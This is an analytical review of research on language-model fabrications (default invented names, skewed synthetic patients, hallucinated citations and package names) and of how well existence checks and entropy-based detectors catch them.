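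They also counted pages containing two of the default surnames on ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers. The monthly count rose to 62 in April 2026, while counts for pairs of comparable surnames, such as Ramirez and Weber, stayed between 2 and 11. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the main search used 36 queries with up to 30 results each and the control search used 15 with up to 10. That difference doesn't easily explain why only the default surnames surged. All six surged together in December 2025, although they belong to three model families with different release dates. Upload dates may therefore show when people began mass-producing such papers, but they don't reliably show which model wrote one.

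The largest discovery was on Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN. Brzozowski and Chung searched for two journal titles, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, and found 1,655 records listed as published in journals they could not trace in Crossref, the main index of published papers. The records gave publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but Zenodo had registered 99% of their identifiers in March and April 2026. (The monthly totals in the paper, 991 and 666, add up to two more than the number of records.) The false journals and dates are strong evidence of a large fraud, regardless of the authors' names.

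Searching for names would have been a poor way to find these records. A search for Elena Vasquez, the most frequent author, would have found only 77 of the 1,655 records (4.7%). Liam Chen appeared on 74 and Sofia Jensen on 48, but a list based on the earlier tests would not have included either name because neither was a default in those tests.

A name can still be good evidence when it appears. Suppose, with invented figures, that a repository holds a million papers, that 1% of them are fakes like these, and that one genuine paper in 100,000 has an author called Elena Vasquez. Her name would appear on about 465 fakes and 10 genuine papers. A search for it would miss more than 95% of the fakes, but about 98% of its flags would be correct. Each mistaken flag would affect a real person. These results depend on how often real researchers have the name, which the study didn't measure.

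The signal may not last. In 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, Brzozowski warns that pages full of these names are now becoming training data for other models. If every model learns to use Elena Vasquez, the name will no longer point to Claude. And if developers train a model to stop defaulting to certain names, a list based on old versions will miss text from new ones.

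### Invented patients compared with real ones

Invented patients, unlike the names of fictional experts, can be compared with a true distribution. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to describe a patient with each of 18 conditions. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times per condition and compared the results with published US figures.

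GPT-4 exaggerated real differences in who gets a disease. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common among women and people of African ancestry, but 81% of the sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 invented were Black women. Rheumatoid arthritis also affects more women than men, but 97% of the invented patients with a stated gender were women. Adding an instruction to consider how common the disease was in each group made little difference.

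GPT-4 also invented substantially more male than female patients with COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women at similar rates. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* reports that 90% of GPT-4's heart failure patients were men, compared with about 50% of real patients. The later GPT-4o was somewhat better, but still overrepresented men in 73% of the heart and circulatory conditions tested.

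More recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did no better. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 and collected 36,000 descriptions. Across the 18 conditions, the median share of Black patients was 44 percentage points above the US figure for o3-mini and 31 points above it for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 points for GPT-4. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the model based its choice of patients on a disease being "more prevalent in" some group and used no actual rates.

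The drift is toward groups associated with a disease, which aren't always the largest groups among real patients. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* tested seven models on 20 diseases and found that the racial skew varied in size and direction between diseases and models. A rule that treats the most common value as suspect would therefore often pick the wrong group.

Even the strongest of these skews is weak evidence that any one patient's record was invented. For heart failure, the likelihood ratio for "male" is 0.90 ÷ 0.50, or 1.8. If a fifth of the records in a file were invented in this way, learning that a patient was male would raise the chance that his record was invented from 20% to only 31%. A batch of records can provide much stronger evidence. If all the records were invented, a sample of eight would be enough to detect the fabrication 81% of the time, using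 seven or more men as the threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. If only a fifth were invented, the NIST formula gives a sample size of about 240. Both sample sizes assume that half of the genuine patients would be men, which could easily be wrong for a particular hospital.

Another weakness of the measurements is that the prompts asked for a case, often for teaching. A medical teacher might deliberately choose a textbook patient over a random one, and Docking and colleagues suggest that models may do the same. If so, the skew partly reflects the request, and a model filling in a missing detail about a real patient might rely less on the stereotype.

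Jang and colleagues compared survey answers invented by GPT-4o with real survey results. They gave the model descriptions of people and asked how each person would answer opinion questions. When they repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, the model gave the same answer every time for 57 of them. The combined answers for 100 described people had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real results. The distance fell to 0.22 when the researchers asked the model to estimate the distribution directly.

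### Whether the same defaults appear in factual answers

There appears to be no published study that measures how often a model's default names from fiction turn up in its false factual answers.

In several suggestive cases, people have presented Elena Vasquez as a real person. 404 Media reports that a company selling supposedly human-written medical research listed her as its founder, and that a false rumour on Facebook about a nurse's dismissal quoted an "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez". The Zenodo papers also list her as an author. But outsiders don't know what the model was asked in any of these cases. A person running a fraud could have requested a fictional founder or a list of plausible authors. The model would then have done what it was told, and the falsehood would have come from the person who published the result.

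The preferences seen in stories could plausibly carry over to factual answers. The same model produces both, and a general preference for familiar text, such as the typicality bias in human ratings, needn't be limited to stories. But the evidence on prompts suggests they may not. "Software developer" and "computer scientist" can produce very different names, so a question about the head of a real company in Warsaw may produce different ones again, because the company's country and industry are strong cues. Golan Vekstein, the chief executive invented in Lu and colleagues' test, isn't on any of these lists. Fabricated references also often name prominent scholars in the field instead of characters like Elara Voss.

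A direct test would need fairly few resources. Researchers could ask one version of a model to name several hundred fictional chief executives, then ask the same version who runs several hundred real but obscure companies, repeating each question. They could check the answers about real companies against company registers and count how often the model's most common fictional names appear among the wrong answers and among the right ones. If Marcus Chen made up 2% of 500 wrong answers, the name would appear ten times, which is enough to notice. Repeating the questions would also show whether the model gave that name every time for the same company or only occasionally.

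## Fabricated references and software packages found in real use

Fabricated references and software packages are among the easiest invented details to detect, because scholarly indexes list most real papers and registries list the packages that programmers can install by name. An existence check means looking up a reference or package in one of these. Such checks have found enough fabrications for researchers to ask whether the invented names lean toward common ones.

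### How existence checks work and where they err

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes the three-step search for each reference's title.

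1. They searched a combined index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Small differences were allowed, such as up to three single-character edits.
2. For titles without a match, a language model removed references to news stories, reports and other non-academic items, and extracted the title again in case the software had misread it. The search then ran a second time, which left 1.54% of references unmatched.
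3. They looked for the remaining references on Google Scholar.

Google Scholar also lists works found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented reference can create its own entry. Zhao and colleagues therefore accepted such an entry only if it had at least three citations. They found that these entries have become much more common since 2024, so checks of whether a work exists may become less reliable.

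Existence checks can wrongly flag genuine references. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference seemed not to exist, in 22 the references were genuine, and 13 cases remained unclear. Unusual formatting caused software errors in some cases, and some of the unclear references were to regional journals in languages other than English.

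Checks can also miss fabrications, especially if they cover only one field, such as the title. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, confirmed 30 hallucinated references among 464 candidates. One had the correct title, venue and identifier for a real paper, but its listed authors were prominent researchers who hadn't written it. A title search would not have exposed the error. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which examines 100 fabricated citations from the AI conference NeurIPS, describes a case in which a valid arXiv number leads to a paper with a different title and authors from those cited. It recommends checking that the title, authors, venue, date and identifier all belong to the same work.

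Software that checks citations sometimes fails to extract a paper's references, so it never looks them up in an index. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) rechecked 50 AI survey papers and found 13 fabricated references. Nine were in papers from which the first version of the audit had extracted no references.

In law, Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* divides citation errors into five types. A database lookup can catch cases that don't exist and names that don't match, but catching the other three types requires access to the court's opinion.

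The main difficulty with packages is that code often names things that aren't packages. Python programs import modules, some of which come with the language, and a module can have a different name from the package that contains it. For example, programmers install PyYAML but import "yaml". *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that failing to exclude Python's built-in modules raised the measured share of invented packages from 24.7% to 32.3%.

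Churilov (2026) corrected a similar error in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Earlier versions reported 127 package names that all five tested models had invented. The November 2026 version reports 104, mainly because 26 names on the old list came from correct import statements. Churilov now looks up every name in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A package's creation date also matters, because someone may have registered the package after the model invented its name.

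### Estimating a rate without labelling references

Some references went unmatched long before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors and gaps in the indexes. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the rate in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as a baseline. They adjust for changes in the venues that papers cite and count only the excess over the baseline as hallucinated. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Extending the trend to the end of the year gives an estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

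This method estimates a rate but can't show which references are hallucinated. Suppose 3 in every 1,000 references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 7 in every 1,000 are unmatched now. The excess is 4, so about 57% of the unmatched references are probably hallucinated. Every unmatched reference from the same period gets that same probability:

probability of being hallucinated = excess rate ÷ (excess rate + baseline rate)

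To test these probabilities, a team of students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. In all four collections, the estimated share of hallucinations fell within the 95% confidence interval of the students' result. The rise is therefore unlikely to be mostly due to delays in indexing new publications. The evidence that language models caused the rise is indirect but fairly good. For instance, arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44.

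Most affected papers contain only a few fabricated references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* found only one or two fabricated citations in 49 of its 53 affected papers. But two of the 50 papers in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* contained 11 of the 13 fabrications.

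This spread makes it hard to detect fabrication in a batch by looking for a lean toward common values. If only 0.39% of the items were fabricated and they leaned as weakly as the July birthdays, then by the NIST formula, detection would take about 26 million items. Zhao and colleagues have enough references to measure a weak lean, but a journal editor with one manuscript does not.

### Unknown names and prominent ones

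Zhao and colleagues studied the author names in references from arXiv papers. They searched Semantic Scholar for papers by anyone with the same full name and kept those close in topic to the citing paper. If any papers remained, they counted the name as matching a real researcher's profile. They then used the probabilities described above to estimate how hallucinated references differ from real ones.

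Authors in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match any profile, so many of them appear to be invented or to come from unrelated fields. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in comparable real references, so a model may also be crediting well-known researchers with papers they never wrote.

Common names could account for part of the apparent prominence. If two researchers in one subfield are both called Wei Zhang, the search combines their papers under a single productive author. Filtering by topic reduces this problem but can't remove it. An invented reference with a common name could seem to credit a prominent scholar. That would still be a drift toward common values, but toward common names instead of famous people.

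Neither result is strong evidence about a single reference. Suppose 80% of authors in real references match a profile. If the share is 22.2% lower in hallucinated references, about 62% of their authors match and 38% don't, compared with 20% who don't match in real references. An unmatched author is then 1.9 times as likely in a hallucinated reference as in a real one. If 0.4% of references are hallucinated, finding an unmatched author raises the probability that the reference is hallucinated to only about 0.8%.

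The lean toward male names is even less useful as a sign of fabrication. The share of authors with male names was 6.4 percentage points higher in hallucinated references than in real ones, a relative increase of 7.6%. These figures imply shares of about 91% and 84%. In a list where 2% of references were hallucinated, a male name would raise the probability that a reference was hallucinated from 2% to 2.15%.

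Hallucinated references also list fewer authors, although research teams have been growing. In many fields the last author is usually more senior than the first, and this pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in hallucinated references. On both features, hallucinated references are less typical than real ones.

Zhao and colleagues found that in papers containing hallucinated references, the valid references also leaned toward more productive and more cited authors than references in similar papers did, probably because a model suggested many of them too. An editor who treated prominent authors as a sign of fabrication in a suspect paper would therefore flag many real references. The differences of 68.8% and 58.3% come from comparisons with real references in other papers, and the gap within a single paper is probably smaller.

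Names repeated within one paper may be more informative. In one survey paper, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* found two invented co-authors on a reference to a real benchmark, and the same two names on another reference for which no record exists. Like the invented author names on Zenodo, these names would not be on a general list of common names, but their repetition is a reason to check both entries.

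### References that models produce without searching

People may have edited or removed references before publication, so published references don't show exactly what a model produced. Closed-book tests, in which a model has to supply references without searching, avoid this problem. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues took the introductions of 166 machine learning papers, replaced the citations with numbered gaps, and asked GPT-4 to suggest a reference for each gap. They did this five times.

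About 64% of the references GPT-4 suggested existed. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the references originally cited, and the bias remained after Algaba and colleagues controlled for year, title length, number of authors and venue. These real references show that GPT-4 drifted toward famous papers, but many were the wrong choice, since only about 17% of all the suggestions appeared in the original paper.

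The non-existent references looked more ordinary than the existing suggestions. Their title lengths and publication years were closer to those of the authors' references. They more often named venues outside the eight that Algaba and colleagues tracked, which included NeurIPS and *Nature*. So a rule that treated famous venues or famous papers as suspicious would mostly flag real papers.

GPT-4 tended to invent references where the correct one had few citations, which fits the theory that models fabricate more often about rare facts. Its suggestions also varied between runs, with an average overlap of only 17% between two sets. That figure includes real references, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 repeated an invented one.

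A different research team, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested four models on 144 questions under five sets of instructions and collected 17,443 references. They compared each reference with possible matches in Crossref and Semantic Scholar and calculated a score:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each part measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. A reference that scores at least 0.85 counts as existing, one that scores from 0.60 up to 0.85 as unresolved, and one that scores lower as fabricated. A reference with a real title, year and venue but entirely wrong authors scores 0.80, so this method marks it as unresolved, whereas title matching alone would accept it.

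Between 36 and 61% of references were unresolved, depending on the model and instructions. In a manual check of 35 of these, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained unresolved, so the reported fabrication rates are probably too low. The highest share of references the method could confirm as real was 47.5%, for Claude Sonnet when asked for a survey of related work.

In this study, an ordinary-looking date revealed little about whether a reference was real. When the researchers asked for papers from a recent period, typically the last five years, the share that existed fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Yet at most 2.6% of any model's references fell outside the requested period. The researchers don't report whether particular authors or titles recurred, so their results can't show whether the models had defaults.

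### Judges named too often

Questions about court cases allow a more direct comparison between a model's answers and the true distribution. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) asked four models, now long out of date, who wrote the majority opinion in each of 5,000 US Supreme Court cases. Between 80% and 88% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and prompt.

The study compared how often each model named each justice with how many opinions that justice had written in the sample. The models named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion, while PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, who is better known for his dissents. (An earlier summary from Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports the preference for Story in GPT-3.5.) A list of famous judges would not have predicted all of these defaults, since some were harder to explain.

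Since most answers were wrong, the excess must come largely from wrong answers. This is some of the clearest evidence that factual errors can drift toward particular names. But it doesn't show that an answer with one of those names is more likely to be wrong, because a model that names Story too often will also be right about many of Story's own cases.

Suppose a model gets 4,400 of the 5,000 cases wrong and names Story 1,000 times, although he wrote only 200 of the opinions. The table shows two possibilities.

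| Story's cases answered correctly | Story's share of wrong answers | Story's share of right answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance that "Story" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 | 22% | 7% | 3.3 | 96% |
| All 200 | 18% | 33% | 0.55 | 80% |

If the model names Story regardless of the case, it will correctly identify about 40 of his opinions, and answers naming him will be wrong more often than the overall rate of 88%. If it recognises all his cases but also names him when it doesn't know the answer, those answers as a whole will be wrong less often than the overall rate. The published comparison would look the same either way, because it shows only how often the model named each justice.

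The greedy answers also don't show whether a model would name Story every time it was asked about the same case. *Large Legal Fictions* sampled ten more answers to each question at temperature 1 and used their agreement with the greedy answer as a measure of confidence. The models were overconfident, and if that was true at every level of confidence, the published figures imply that about 64% of GPT-4's sampled answers matched its greedy answer, compared with about 31% for PaLM 2. Repeated sampling would therefore probably have exposed more of PaLM 2's wrong names than GPT-4's.

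### Package names that nobody registered

Invented package names can create a security risk because anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, the package registries for Python and JavaScript. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone uploads malicious software under a name that models often invent, so that programmers who follow a model's suggestion will install it.

In April 2026, Churilov gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and collected 199,840 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6 and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The questions came from an earlier experiment on 16 models from 2023 and 2024, in which the average rates were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

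The invented names are new but often made of familiar parts. For a test in *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) made up similar names such as "serde_ultra", which adds an ordinary word to the name of a real Rust package, "serde". The addition is six characters long, so a check only for small spelling mistakes would miss it. In the earlier experiment, 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two single-character edits of a real package, and 48.6% were at least six edits away. Real JavaScript packages had the same names as 8.7% of them, so whether a name counts as invented depends on which registry is checked.

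A few invented package names recur often enough to be strong defaults. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, which made up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). More than half of the 104 are a single edit away from the name of a registered package, which suggests that the shared names are closer to real ones than most invented names are. Four others are modules of Ember, a JavaScript framework, that programmers can import but can't install separately.

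The 42% probably overstates how well a list of those names would work on new questions. All five models answered the same questions, so they may have shared a name because of a question's wording rather than a general habit. Names that appear often are also more likely to turn up in all five models' answers. On average, only 22% of the names that either model in a pair invented were invented by both. In the earlier experiment, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models.

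A list of invented package names has one advantage over a list of common human names, because no correct answer can recommend installing a package that doesn't exist. But a registry lookup would catch every nonexistent package, including those not on the list. The list becomes useful once somebody registers an invented name, since the lookup then finds a package. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. The list of shared names was accidentally published, which had no detectable effect on how often people registered them, but the comparison was so small that it could only have detected a large increase.

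The earlier experiment also tested whether the models would repeat their inventions. The researchers chose 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%.

Such a split is hard to explain if most invented names have a middling probability. A name has an even chance of appearing in all ten repeats if its probability is about 93%, and in none of them if its probability is about 7%. The models therefore seem to have produced nearly the same name every time for some questions and widely varying names for others, and repeated sampling would catch only the names that vary.

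These fixed answers may not recur across questions. The 104 shared names show that some inventions do recur widely, but the repetition test doesn't show how many of the near-certain names were also widely shared.

### Which fabrications people keep

Authors may delete references that look strange and keep the ones that look plausible. Published fabrications could therefore seem more typical than the ones a model produces. Suppose a model credits half of its invented papers to prominent researchers and half to unknown ones, and authors delete 20% of the first group and 60% of the second. Prominent researchers would then be credited with two thirds of the remaining fabrications, even though the model did not favor them.

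No one has directly measured this effect for references, but a test of language models shows that ordinary-looking names can escape notice. Dasu and colleagues asked 17 open-weight models to use packages that didn't exist. The models caught misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time, but they wrote code for correctly spelled fictional names 94% of the time. Human authors may behave differently, especially if they know the literature well.

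Checks after submission seem to remove few individual hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of hallucinated references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with the published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. According to Naddaf and Quill, however, Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in publications. Both findings can be true if journals reject many papers that contain such references, because the bioRxiv comparison includes only papers that journals accepted. Rejecting a whole paper removes its plausible and implausible references together, so any selection for plausibility probably happens mostly before submission.

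Collections of reported cases may also contain too many real names, because researchers can discover invented references to their own work. Naddaf and Quill describe how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received a Google Scholar alert about a dentistry paper that cited him. He didn't recognise the reference, which turned out to be a corrupted version of one of his preprints. References to authors who don't exist can't be discovered this way. Zhao and colleagues avoid this bias by checking every reference with a title.

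The package experiments avoid selection by authors because the researchers recorded the models' answers directly. Invented packages found in working software would be a very different sample. A reference to a non-existent paper can remain in a bibliography for years, but installing a non-existent package fails immediately, and the programmer has to replace it. Most invented names that survive in working code are therefore probably ones that somebody has since registered.

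## Trials of detectors based on repeated sampling and entropy

Details can be looked up only where an index exists, and no registry lists most people's birthdays or the year a village school opened. Researchers have therefore also built detectors that need only the model and look for signs of uncertainty, such as different answers to the same question. These detectors should work well when the model's fallback distribution is spread out and badly when it is concentrated on one value.

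### From token entropy to semantic entropy

Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about a single next token. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use the standard formula:

H = −Σ p × ln p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p is each token's probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The four words in the earlier toy case had probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, which gives an entropy of 1.21 nats. The entropy would be 1.39 if the words were equally likely and 0 if one word had all the probability. A simple detector averages the entropy over all the tokens in an answer and flags answers with a high average.

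Calculating entropy from the model's probabilities takes only one answer and can expose a guess even under greedy decoding. In the earlier birthday example, greedy decoding could return 1 January for every unknown person even though that date had a probability of only 5%. If the other dates share the remaining 95% evenly, the entropy is 5.8 nats, close to the maximum of 5.9 for 365 equally likely dates. However, some commercial services don't provide the probabilities this detector needs.

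Token entropy also does not separate uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about wording. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" while giving very little to any other city.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, compares whole answers instead. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, describe a version based on word counts. The model answers once at temperature zero and several more times at a high temperature. A program counts the words in the sampled answers, then works out how probable each word of the first answer would be if somebody drew it from those counts. The score is

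1 − exp(−average negative log-probability)

which is one minus the geometric mean of the word probabilities. If the first answer is a single word that makes up 40% of the sampled words, the score is 0.6. If every sample is that same word, the score is 0. A higher score therefore means less agreement, although Datta and colleagues describe the direction the other way round.

*SelfCheck-Eval*, which builds on this method, also counts words that are close in meaning, and assumes that hallucinated content looks unusual beside typical responses to similar questions. A detector that uses a list of default values assumes the opposite. If a model gives the same default in every sample, that default is the least unusual answer possible, so a word count will not flag it.

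Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in 2024, groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, with random sampling.
2. A language model or a specialised program compares the answers. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other.
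3. The entropy formula is then applied to the groups, with each group's share of the answers as its probability. (The standard version weights the answers by the model's own probabilities, but the two versions perform similarly.)

Suppose ten answers about someone's birthplace are London four times, Paris three times, Warsaw twice and Rome once. The semantic entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28 nats

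Entropy is 0 when all ten answers are identical and 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, when all ten differ. It depends only on the sizes of the groups of matching answers, not on whether the answers are right.

Grouping answers can also cause errors. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes just as 1998. The software put these in separate groups, so a correct answer looked like a confabulation. Datta and colleagues instead grouped answers whose numerical representations were similar enough. With invented dates, that might cause the opposite error, such as grouping the contradictory birthdays "3 March" and "4 March" together because the phrases are similar.

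### Results on ordinary questions

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedical questions and arithmetic word problems. Its average AUROC over the 30 combinations was 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, asking the model to judge whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.687.

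The test counted every wrong answer as an error, including the learned misconceptions that Farquhar and colleagues exclude from their definition of confabulation. They therefore treat the results as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors. They also argue that arbitrary errors must be a main kind of error, since semantic entropy beat a classifier that can also detect other kinds. That inference is weak, because the classifier may have been poor, and later researchers have trained much better ones.

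Their test on biographies is closer to the problem of invented details. They had GPT-4 write about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and split the text into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the entropy of those answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Since the labels were only true or false, the result doesn't show whether the false claims leaned toward common places or dates.

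Villani and colleagues found lower scores in a newer comparison of 17 detectors on ten models and eight question sets. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy scored between 0.53 and 0.65 depending on the questions, and SelfCheckGPT between 0.48 and 0.69. Their own method, which combines the average and the highest token entropy in a single answer, scored between 0.62 and 0.74. These figures are slightly uncertain because they used a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to label hallucinations and calibrated their method on the same answers they tested it on.

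They also note that their method loses power on answers shorter than ten tokens. Many names and dates are shorter than that, so the method may be least reliable on the details that matter here. However, it does not need ten samples, so it takes much less computation.

The newest models in that comparison belong to the GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025. Farquhar and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 for the biographies. None of the detector trials described here used a frontier model from 2026, and most used open models small enough to run on a few processors.

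### Asking for a reference's authors

Consistency can also be tested by asking a different question. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked models for a second detail that they should be able to give correctly if the first were real. The researchers took the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions.

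They chose 200 computer science topics and prompted each of six models to list five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. If a search engine found no exact match for a title, they labelled it hallucinated. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models invented between 59.6% and 76.7%. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each one's labels matched the search-based labels for at least 99.

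For each title, they then asked the same model three times, in separate sessions, who the authors were, and had the model estimate how much the lists overlapped. If it named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in the next, the title was probably invented. For GPT-4 this check had an AUROC of 0.878. Asking GPT-4 ten times whether the paper existed did about as well, at 0.887, but the question about authors worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. None of the checks was effective on the smaller Llama models.

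The failures are especially relevant to default values. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, when asked three times who wrote it, named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman each time. Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. For the invented *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, two of the three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. Agrawal and colleagues explain that the model kept producing a "likely author" for the title.

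These authors are defaults that depend on the title's wording. They would not be on a list of common names, and Hillier would be an absurd guess for a paper on cryptography. But they are prominent in their field, like many of the researchers named in published hallucinated references.

A consistency check could raise the share of prominent names among the invented references it misses, as authors could by deleting references that look strange. If 30% of a model's invented references had a prominent likely author, and the check caught 40% of those and 90% of the others, that share would rise to 72% among the references that remained.

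The check can also reject real papers, because a model may have learned a title without learning who wrote it. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that looking up a reference in an index uses fewer resources and is more accurate. They used references as a convenient test for methods that might work on details that no index covers.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan and colleagues separated repeated errors from varying ones. For every question a model got wrong with greedy decoding, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent, and otherwise inconsistent. They then tested detectors on each kind separately, using the same number of errors and the same number of right answers in both tests. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

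| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe of hidden states, trained on other questions | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe of hidden states, trained on similar questions | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

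Semantic entropy fails on these errors almost by definition. If all the samples agree on a wrong answer, its entropy is zero, the lowest possible score, so a right answer can only tie with it or look more suspect. If 92% of the right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.46, because each tie counts as half and every other pair counts as zero. No set of errors chosen this way could score above 0.5 on the same samples. The published scores range from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two sets of questions, so the calculation must have differed slightly, perhaps by using new samples. The lower score for answer probability is also nearly automatic, because an answer that appears in all 15 samples usually has a high probability.

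The drop for the other detectors is more informative because the definition of self-consistent errors does not guarantee it. A model could still recognise, when asked, that an answer it always gives is false, and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, could still tell that answer apart from a fact. Both methods did worse on self-consistent errors for all four models tested.

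Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in five Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Since AUROC is an average over pairs of wrong and right answers, a detector's score on a mixture of the two kinds of error lies between its scores on each kind. With the table's figures, semantic entropy would score about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. If the trend continues, semantic entropy will therefore become less useful as models improve.

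Faulty reference answers could produce a similar trend, because every model that knew the fact would be marked wrong. But then different models would usually make the same "error", and the overlap mentioned earlier between Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 70B was only 9.6%. Faulty reference answers therefore probably explain at most a small part of the trend.

Sampling temperature also affects which errors count as self-consistent. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 80% and another answer 20%, each as a single token. At temperature 1, 15 samples would all return the wrong answer only 3.5% of the time. At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 94%, and all 15 samples would return it 40% of the time. Some of these errors are therefore strong leans toward one answer, which sampling at a higher temperature would expose.

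Misconceptions are another source of repeated errors. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested detectors on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular false beliefs. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 for all four models compared. The test used prepared right and wrong answers to each question. This puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because it normally measures how much the answers to a question vary, regardless of which answer is being judged. The false answers are also common in the training text, so the low score is stronger evidence about stored falsehoods than about invented details.

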